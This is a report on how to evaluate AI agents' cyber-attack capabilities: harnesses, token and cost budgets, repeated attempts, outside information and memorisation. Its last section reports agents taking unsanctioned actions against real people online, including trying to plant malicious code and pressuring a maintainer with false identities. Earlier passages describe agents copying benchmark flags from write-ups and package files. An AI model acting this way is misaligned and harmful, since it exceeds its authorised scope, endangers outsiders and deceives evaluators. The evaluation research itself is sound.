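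Some pairings of model and harness did show real harness effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably partly because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a length limit cuts off its reply. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's solve rate on the hardest tasks was 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

If Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tasks also change outcome 13% of the time on a rerun, chance alone gives the gap between two models on 63 tasks a standard error of about 4.5 points. Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands is then less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, while GPT-6 Astra's 30-point lead in PI is more than six standard errors. The evidence that the harness changed the size of the gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

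The same luck inflates a model's score when it is the best of several. If 13% of task results change on a rerun, the score from a single run on 45 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. If four harnesses were equally good for a model, taking the highest of its four scores would add about 4 points on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on practice tasks and scoring the model on different ones.

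Luck can't explain everything, however. MiniMax M3's two averages in Zhang and colleagues' study differ by 32 points, and each covers four runs of 45 tasks. More likely, a harness has a small effect when it supports the model properly and a large one when some part of the connection fails. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research and development tasks, and they ranked in the same order in a shared Claude Code harness, their own developers' harnesses and OpenCode. A tester can't know in advance, though, whether changing the harness will change the ranking.

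### What the cyber evidence adds

Cyber studies that test several models on several harnesses are fewer and smaller. The clearest interaction between model and harness is still in Project Naptime, whose harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score to the maximum of 1.00 but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

The harness made almost no difference to success in *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents against commercial endpoint-security software. Each pairing of model and harness had 18 runs. GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded in 15 runs in each of Codex CLI, Claude Code and OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash succeeded in 17, 17 and 16 respectively.

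With so few runs and scores so close to the maximum, the test could have missed a moderate harness effect. Yuan and colleagues had also picked these two models for their high success rates in Codex CLI and reused those runs, which may slightly inflate that harness's results. Effort varied much more across harnesses than the success rate did. GLM-5.3 Flash made 212 repair attempts in Codex CLI, 34 in Claude Code and 11 in OpenCode, so a stricter limit on attempts might have led to clearer differences in success rate between the harnesses.

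Different harnesses may also solve different puzzles. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports that, with the same model throughout, the best single harness solved 15 of 33 Cybench puzzles and four harnesses together solved 17. The gain is weak evidence that variety helps, because using four harnesses also means more attempts. The paper also reports that its own tool, which lets the harnesses share findings, solved 19.

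Setting the same limits for every model can still put some at a disadvantage. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built on real software flaws, pairs models with four harnesses and allows each agent 90 minutes and $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 costs much more per token than the other models, so it can do less work for $10. The paper also reports its results without the cost cap.

How well a model fits the harness also affects estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on practice networks and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens at each task. GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and nearly seven months before it on The Last Ones, a practice network. AISI treats this lag as the time defenders have to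 prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards.

AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the open-weight models' maximum capability because it did no elicitation specific to them. The real lag may therefore be shorter than four to seven months, but only if the setup underestimated the closed models by less. AISI gives no figure for the underestimate.

The effect may be more than slight for some models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In some of Li and colleagues' general tests, Kimi K3's scores depended on the harness more than any other model's did. It solved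 11% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in OpenHands and in PI but 29% in openJiuwen. Even 29% was far below the best scores of Claude Opus 5 (57%) and GPT-6 Astra (60%), so a poor fit with the harness probably doesn't account for the whole gap on The Last Ones.

### How many harnesses and repeats a fair ranking needs

A product comparison needs only one harness per model, plus enough tasks and repeats to tell the scores apart. A claim about the models themselves needs several harnesses, and extra tasks can't replace them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, express this with a formula:

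reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance from differences between models that hold across tasks and harnesses. T is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, H is the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variance, including luck. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. A reliability of 1 means that all the measured differences between models hold across tasks and harnesses.

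Suppose M and T are 1, H is 0.5 and E is 3.3. Running 40 tasks in one harness gives a reliability of 0.62. Tripling the tasks to 120 raises it only to 0.65, but running the original 40 tasks in each of three harnesses raises it to 0.82 with the same number of runs. Reliability in one harness cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks are used, because adding tasks does not shrink the H term.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real data from 22 general agent benchmarks. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairings of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Their estimates of the harness term are rough because many of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses.

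The number of repeats needed depends on the gap the tester wants to detect. Liu and Han calculate that one run on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Cyber benchmarks are often closer to the smaller size. If a benchmark has 40 puzzles and 13% of outcomes change on a rerun, a tester who runs each model once can detect a gap of about 16 points four times in five. Three runs per model reduce that gap to about 9 points, and ten runs reduce it to about 5. The 13% comes from coding tasks, so cyber testers should measure their own rate by rerunning one unchanged setup.

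Three harnesses, with three runs per puzzle in each, is a sensible minimum for ranking models on cyber tests, though these studies don't settle the right number. The set could include a simple neutral harness and the developers' own harnesses where they accept other companies' models. For two models and 40 puzzles, this takes 720 runs. It gives each model nine runs per puzzle, enough to detect a gap of about 5 points between the models' averages across those three harnesses. If the order of the models changes between harnesses by more than reruns would explain, the tester should publish the score for each pairing of model and harness and not declare an overall winner.

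## Setting token budgets, turn limits and numbers of attempts

In *CyberGym-E2E*, the benchmark built on real software flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 37.9% of tasks when each run could cost at most $10, and on 62.6% of the same tasks with the same harness and no cost limit. Testers who have chosen a fair set of harnesses therefore still have to set the limits, and a limit that hardly affects one model may stop another early.

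### Six limits

| Limit | What uses it up | What it cuts off first |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | Everything the model reads and writes, including the record it rereads at every turn | Long tasks and tasks with long output |
| Turns per run | Each action, however small | Tasks with many small steps, such as a conversation with a server |
| Wall-clock time | Slow programs and slow model servers, as well as the agent's own work | Scans, software builds and long searches |
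| Money per run | Tokens multiplied by the model's prices | Long tasks, for expensive models |
| Attempts per task | Each fresh start | Tasks that the model solves only occasionally |
| Submissions per run | Each answer the agent hands in | Tasks where a rejection helps the agent find the right answer |

Turn limits don't convert to token budgets at a fixed rate. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, that a limit of 50 turns corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns took about 34 times as many tokens, probably mostly because the model processes a growing record of the run again at each turn.

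A turn limit favours models that do a lot in each turn. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.5 made about 21 tool calls per Cybench run on average, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, made about 145. Most models solved few puzzles after 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving some after 800. A limit of 50 calls would probably have had little effect on GPT-5.5's score but lowered DeepSeek v4 Flash's a lot.

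A cost limit favours cheap models. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the agent receives a project's code and must find a flaw, write an input that makes the program crash, and fix the flaw without breaking the project's own tests. The researchers ran 615 of these tasks with a time limit of 90 minutes and several cost limits:

| Model | $1 limit | $2 limit | $5 limit | $10 limit | No cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
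| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | – |

At $1 per task, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about twelve times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. At $10, Opus 4.5 ranked third, and more than half of its runs had ended at the cost limit. Without that limit, it scored highest in the table, but the other models were still limited to $10 each, so that ranking isn't fair either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 0.2 points when its budget rose from $5 to $10, so the budget was not its main limitation.

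The researchers also describe diminishing returns to extra time. Gemini 3 Pro fits that description, gaining 8.3 points when the time limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes and 1.8 points from 60 to 90. But Opus 4.5, with no cost limit, gained 9.3 points and then 10.9 over the same two increases, so 90 minutes was probably still too short for it.

Small budgets have legitimate uses if the tester discloses them. *CT0* (2026) tests its language model for security work on Cybench's guided subtasks, with one attempt, at most five steps and no extended reasoning. It argues that a Cybench score reported without its budget measures the budget as much as the model. Such omissions are common. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, few of which concern security, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

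### What repeated attempts can show

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single run succeeds, applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its runs across a set of tasks. If its chance is 20% on every task, pass@5 is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@5 is 20%, the same as pass@1. Testers therefore have to calculate pass@k for each task and then take the mean.

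Real results can be close to the second case. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Opus 4.5 got a second run at every task it had failed, with a summary of its first run and an explanation of why the result had not passed. Its share of solved tasks rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. If its chance of success had been 34.1% on every task, even a second attempt without feedback would have raised the share to 57%. *CyberGym-E2E* reports that without such feedback, the vast majority of tasks that fail once fail again, because the agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

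The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so each run must start from a fresh copy of the target with no memory of earlier runs. An attacker who learns from failures may succeed more often than pass@k, as the second runs with feedback did, while an attacker whose first attempt raises an alarm will succeed less often.

When a tester has only a few runs, putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. McFadyen and colleagues use an unbiased estimate. If c of n runs succeeded, it is

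pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%, while the simple formula gives 66%. The tester needs at least k runs per task.

Pass@k describes an attacker's chances only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. That is easy when success means crashing a program, and repeated attempts were useful in Naptime because an automatic check could identify a success. But an attacker who has five candidate answers, no way to test them and only one chance to use one has about the same chance of success as with a single attempt, p.

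### What 50 million tokens adds

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, published results from tests with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of context compaction to allow such long runs.

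According to AISI, larger budgets rarely changed results before November 2025 because many models stopped making progress early. This was also true of the two open models that government institutes tested in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Their success rates rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens, and nearly all their successes came before 2.5 million. In the AISI and Irregular tests, both older and newer models did better with the larger budgets, and the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

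AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

S(B) ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

S(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, and b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds. If b were 3 (an invented figure), going from 10 to 50 million tokens would add about 7 points. The next 3 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 3 after that another 100 million. The relationship can't hold indefinitely, since no success rate can pass 100%, but within the tested range there was no obvious budget at which to stop.

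The cost per run is modest, but repeated runs add up. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few. Five runs at each of 71 tasks, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI cautions that its samples are too small to give precise success rates, and that it can't say how much of the gain comes from the harness rather than the model. Its example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million is an illustration, not a measurement.

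McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, analysed a larger set of cyber runs in which ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted each of 71 CTF tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network, five times each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The researchers used the same runs to plot success at every smaller budget.

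At the token limit, all ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks, and so were three of the five on The Last Ones. The criterion is lenient, however, because a curve counts as rising if it gains at least 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of tokens, equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. With 355 runs per model, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough. The results show that the limit was too low to measure the models' best performance, but not by how much.

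On the CTF tasks, newer models solved harder tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve. The researchers estimate that the newest model would use about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on a task of average difficulty, or about 40% as many counting only tasks that every model could solve. Newer models still benefit more from large budgets, because they can use the extra tokens on hard tasks that older models can't solve at any tested budget.

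### Feedback, and one long run against several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested two choices that testers often treat as details. Their five benchmarks covered mathematics, software, medicine and academic knowledge, so the results are only indirectly relevant to cyber tasks. Six models each had ten runs per task in one simple harness. In five of those runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved.

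Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 percentage points on average. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks are the closest of the five to cyber work, the gains were 12.4 and 8.4 points, and the benefit of feedback was not statistically significant. An agent on a command line can often check its work by running it, so it has less need for a tester to confirm the answer.

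The scores without feedback are still generous, because the researchers counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct. When they scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

The other choice was whether to spend a fixed number of tokens on one long run or to divide it among several short ones. If p(B) is the success rate of a run with B tokens, one long run is better when

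p(B) > 1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

If a run with 50 million tokens succeeds 40% of the time, five independent runs with 10 million tokens each are more likely to produce at least one success only if each has more than about a 10% chance of succeeding.

At the largest budgets, ten short runs scored higher on average than one long run on all five benchmarks. The gain was 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 6 on Terminal-Bench and 3 on software repair. On the last two, short runs matched one long run only near the top of the tested range, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of the newest did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run on the mathematics benchmark.

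Splitting a token budget across several attempts would probably be a mistake on a task as long as The Last Ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished that network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who divided 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions, even for a model that could finish in one run of 100 million.

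### How budgets change time horizons

Token budgets strongly affect time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI identified the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. That token count rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need for the task. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, and results on those tasks largely determine a strong model's time horizon.

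AISI's rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week is too coarse for setting a budget. AISI also reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent applies to human time, a 40-hour task would need at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, compared with about a thousand times as many under the rule of thumb.

For the current best models, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The longer estimates are less certain. When AISI published its earlier horizons, its longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure extrapolates beyond the tasks it tested.

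The token budget also changes how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that slope is on a logarithmic scale, a time horizon that doubles every four months at 2.5 million tokens would double every two and a half months at 50 million.

AISI still uses the small budget to track progress. It says the budget keeps results comparable over time, and that without a limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The small budget is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it probably understates the rate of progress.

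The more serious error is to compare time horizons measured at different token budgets. An increase from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February 2026. Someone who compared an old model's horizon at 2.5 million tokens with a new model's at 50 million could mistake the effect of the larger budget for that much progress.

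### Cost per success

A success rate doesn't show whether an attacker could afford the successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful runs to estimate the average cost per success for an attacker who can keep trying.

Counting only successful runs makes attacks look far cheaper than they are. In one of Irregular's tasks, which involved a flawed use of encryption, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Successful runs cost $2.87, but at $3.81 per run overall, each success cost $224. In another, a multi-step attack on a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs. Successful runs cost $7.15, but at $40.18 per run overall, each success cost $965. Similarly, AISI reports that when a model found an attack on a misconfigured system, the attack cost under £150 in tokens and the whole project cost under £1,000.

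The cost per success is unstable at such low success rates. At $3.81 per run, one success in 60 runs gives $229 per success, and two successes give $114.

The Cybench results in *Beyond Success Rate* show how cost limits interact with this measure. The agents didn't know their budgets, so the researchers could replay finished runs and count only the successes that came before a lower limit:

| Model | Success within $0.80 per run | Success in the full run | Gain in points (95% interval) |
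|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |

All three models had a $2.10 limit in the full runs. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained nothing, but its limit was $0.75 from the start, so there was no more expensive run to replay.

The researchers calculate cost per solve by dividing the cost of three runs per puzzle by the average number of puzzles solved in one pass, so their figure is about three times the cost per successful run. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, 117 runs with the $0.80 limit cost $30.43 and produced 89 successes, or $0.34 each. With the $2.10 limit they cost $48.88 and produced 101 successes, or $0.48 each. The 12 extra successes cost $1.54 each. The lower limit costs less per success, but the higher one is worth the extra $18 for a tester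 who wants to know the most that the model can do.

Refusals can make cost per success meaningless. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest figure of any model with at least one success, about $0.14, because it refused 106 of its 117 runs almost immediately, at very little cost.

### Choosing a budget

AISI and Irregular expect cost per success to fall as the budget rises from a very low level, where few runs succeed, and then to rise as more of the money goes to runs that can no longer succeed. Their results on difficult tasks followed this pattern.

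Suppose a tester gives a model 20 runs at one hard task, with up to 100 million tokens each, and tokens cost $0.20 per million on average. Eight runs succeed, after 8, 14, 18, 22, 30, 36, 44 and 80 million tokens, and twelve use up the whole budget. The tester can then work out what lower limits would have given:

| Token limit | Successes in 20 runs | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
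|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | $39.60 | $39.60 | – |
| 25 million | 4 | $92.40 | $23.10 | $17.60 |
| 50 million | 7 | $164.40 | $23.49 | $24.00 |
| 100 million | 8 | $290.40 | $36.30 | $126.00 |

Cost per success is lowest at a limit of about 25 million tokens and hardly changes up to 50 million. An attacker with $50 could afford ten runs at the 25-million limit, with an 89% chance of at least one success, or three runs at the 100-million limit, with a 78% chance. A test meant to represent that attacker should use the lower limit and report pass@10.

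A test of the model's best performance should allow at least 100 million tokens, because one success came at 80 million, and the limit should rise if late successes keep coming. The extra success costs $126 here, which would matter to a petty criminal but not to a state. The best limit also differs between tasks, so a limit chosen on easy tasks will cut off attempts at hard ones.

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It is also working on ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. If the logarithmic relationship held reliably, a tester could fit it to runs of up to 10 million tokens and extrapolate. But a model may stop improving just above the tested range, so for now testers still need at least a few long runs.

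### When a larger budget doesn't help

A model's performance can level off as its token budget grows because the task is too hard or too easy for it. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving before 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 lacked the ability to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. An earlier study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released up to February 2026 on two practice networks and found no plateau. Mythos Preview came out later, and its plateau may partly reflect a network that had become too easy.

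Other runs use up their tokens without getting closer to a solution. The agent may have made an early error that it can't undo, or settled on a wrong idea. This may be why one of the two open models tested by the government institutes succeeded almost no more often on Cybench with a larger limit. A tester who sees many runs stopped by the limit should try a larger budget on a few tasks before using it on all of them.

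AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, mathematics and security. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

AISI reports that even with a generous budget, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A tester who wants to know whether any available model can carry out a particular attack therefore shouldn't assume that the newest one is the strongest at it.

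### Whether the agent would know that it had succeeded

AISI told the agents in its cyber tests whether they had succeeded. With a budget of 50 million tokens, this helps considerably, because an agent that wrongly treats a task as finished would otherwise stop early.

Real attackers sometimes get an equally clear signal, since a login either works or fails and a crashing program is easy to notice. But someone searching a company's network for its most valuable data gets no message confirming that the search is over. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the testers observe that a flag pushes agents to keep working after partial progress, and they expect noisier results in real penetration tests, where success is gradual. They also ran a less guided test, in which the agents had to choose their own targets within a wide domain, but kept the flags so that they could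 score it.

No one has measured the size of this effect on AISI's cyber tasks, because all of those runs included the feedback signal. The Terminal-Bench result suggests that the effect may be small when an agent can run its own checks. It could be much larger for an open-ended intrusion. To estimate that risk, a tester should run the same tasks with and without the signal. In the runs without it, the tester should count only the answer that the agent presents as final.

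## Deciding what outside information the agent may use

OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had a published description of each, but only 1 without the descriptions (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Testers therefore have to decide what an agent may read while it works, from nothing to the whole internet.

### Five levels of access

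When someone reports a flaw in a product, the maker usually publishes a fix and an advisory, a short public notice that describes the problem. Many flaws also get an entry in the public CVE database. Researchers call a flaw a one-day vulnerability when it is public but some systems still lack the fix, and a zero-day when the maker doesn't know about it yet.

| What the agent can use | Real attacker it resembles | Main drawback |
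|---|---|---|
| No outside network | An agent on a machine with no route to the internet | Rules out checks that almost any attacker could make |
| A stored copy of documentation | Someone looking for a zero-day with manuals and general guides | The copy may lack a page that the task needs |
| The flaw's public advisory | Someone targeting systems whose owners haven't installed the fix | Removes most of the work of finding the flaw |
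| The fix itself | Someone comparing the old and new versions of a program just after an update | Also shows roughly where the flaw is |
| The open internet | Most real attackers | The agent may find a published solution or affect outsiders |

Researchers disagree about how much information is realistic to give the agent. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects, can supply a description of the flaw, a crash report or the fix. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* calls the description alone the most realistic choice and treats the crash report and the fix as leaks of the solution. That is right for a developer who has received a bug report. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *CyberGym*, point out that attackers routinely study fixes to attack systems that don't have them yet. Anyone can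 read the fix for open-source software, so withholding it would make the test harder than the real attack.

Tests on practice networks can also vary how much information the agent gets. In *AgentCyberRange*, an agent moving through an internal network gets no extra information at the lowest level, a map of the network at the next, and specific weaknesses at the highest. An agent with the map starts with knowledge that a former employee is more likely to have than a stranger.

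### What a description of the flaw adds

Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 91-line harness with a browser, a terminal and web search, and allowed five attempts per flaw. Without descriptions of the flaws, the agent identified the right one in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, so the descriptions probably helped with exploiting flaws as well as finding them. Memory doesn't explain the high score with descriptions, because GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. However, a description also supplies good search terms, so some of the gain may have come from pages the agent found online.

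CyberGym measures the effect on a much larger set of tasks. The agent has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the fixed one. With only the source code, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks. Adding a description of the flaw (median length 24 words) raised the rate to 9.4%, and the crash report and the fix raised it much further. The 3.5% understates the model's ability to find flaws, because an agent that finds a different flaw usually gets no credit.

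CyberGym's vulnerability descriptions are probably more helpful than typical advisories. Wang and colleagues had a model rephrase the developers' notes on each fix, and left out flaws whose notes were too vague about the location or cause.

The best CyberGym score in the original paper was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. If these come from the benchmark's main setting, which gives the agent a description of the vulnerability, that setting has little room left to separate the strongest models. Testing them with only the source code would be more informative.

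The evidence from CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, is less clear. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o in three harnesses, with and without the catalogue's description of each flaw. The results section reports success on up to 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it, but the introduction gives 13% as the best rate with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original results as 10.0% and 12.5%, a difference of one flaw.

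One of the three harnesses, AutoGPT, did better without the vulnerability descriptions. Its logs show that without them it sometimes found and exploited an easier flaw than the one described. A description can therefore steer an agent away from the easiest way in, so a tester who wants the highest score should run the agent both with and without one.

*CyberEvolver* uses a revised version of CVE-Bench because an audit found faults in the original evaluation. It also notes that OpenAI's CVE-Bench result for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from a test without descriptions or source code. That result isn't comparable with earlier scores that relied on descriptions.

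A larger budget can partly make up for missing information. *CyberGym-E2E* also has an easier setting, in which the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and the resulting crash log, and only has to write the fix. With $10 per task, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 84.1% of tasks in this setting, 46 points more than on the full task. Without a cost limit, it succeeded on 85.8%, and the gap fell to 23 points. A tester who withholds information and sets a small budget may therefore badly underestimate what an attacker with time to search could do.

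### Research or looking up the answer

Human players search the web during CTF competitions, so *CTFusion* treats searching as a normal part of solving puzzles. But old puzzles often have write-ups, which are published solutions that explain the key steps and may include the flag. To see what an agent would do with write-ups, *CTFusion* added web search to the D-CIPHER harness and tested it with three models on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench.

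Web search raised the success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves out of 540. In the logs, the researchers counted 71 attempts to use an existing solution. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. These 71 attempts could account for all 62 extra solves, but the paper doesn't report how many of them turned a failure into a success.

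The same agent also did legitimate research. On a 2023 puzzle, it searched for common challenge types and general techniques, read an introductory guide, and then worked out the solution from the program itself. The original D-CIPHER solved this puzzle without searching.

A useful test for allowing a page is whether it would still help someone if the puzzle had never existed. Programming manuals and general guides pass this test, but write-ups of the puzzle and copies of the benchmark don't. The test works less well for real products, because real attackers can use published exploits too. An agent that finds and adapts one shows what an attacker could do, but not that the model could have developed the exploit itself.

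### What the model already remembers

Cutting the network connection doesn't remove solutions that a model saw in training. *CTFusion* tried to measure this effect by telling models to rely only on reasoning and to use no pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the puzzle. Two models attempted the 180 puzzles with and without this instruction. Together they solved 49 out of 360 without it and 35 with it. GPT-4.1 went from 26 to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18. The researchers concluded that a significant part of the agent's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

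The instruction can't cleanly separate recall from skill. Everything a model knows about security is pre-trained knowledge, including how common encryption mistakes work. The researchers meant to allow such general knowledge, but the wording doesn't say so, and a model that took it literally would also do worse on puzzles it had never seen. A model also probably can't tell reliably whether an idea comes from a remembered write-up or from general skill, so it may keep using remembered solutions despite the instruction. The drop could therefore overstate or understate recall.

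Luck could also explain some of the difference. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent samples, a difference of 14 solves or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. A better experiment would also try the instruction on puzzles published after the models' training cutoffs. If scores fell by a similar proportion on those puzzles, the instruction would be hurting performance in general.

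Comparing tasks from before and after a training cutoff avoids the need for an instruction. The two CyberGym benchmarks did this by the date on which each flaw became public:

| Model | Benchmark | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% |
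| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | CyberGym-E2E | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit | CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both papers conclude that memory has little effect. That seems right for the Claude models, but the evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which scored much lower on newer flaws. Only 142 tasks came from after GPT-4.1's cutoff, and a 95% interval for its drop runs from about 0 to 8 points, so memory could account for none of the 9.7% or most of it. The newer flaws might also be harder, although Wang and colleagues found that the inputs needed to trigger them were about as long as for older flaws.

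Memory may matter more for CTF puzzles, where a short flag and a full explanation are often online, than for CyberGym, where the answer is a specially built input file. In *CTFusion*, the tested agents averaged 14.4% on the old NYU puzzles and 6.3% in five live competitions with previously unpublished puzzles. The two sets had broadly similar difficulty ratings, but the ratings are crude, and the researchers say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and memory. The three models ranked in the same order in both settings.

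### What happened when AISI left the internet on

Access to the live internet can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two practice networks in a total of 122 runs. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity.

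In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

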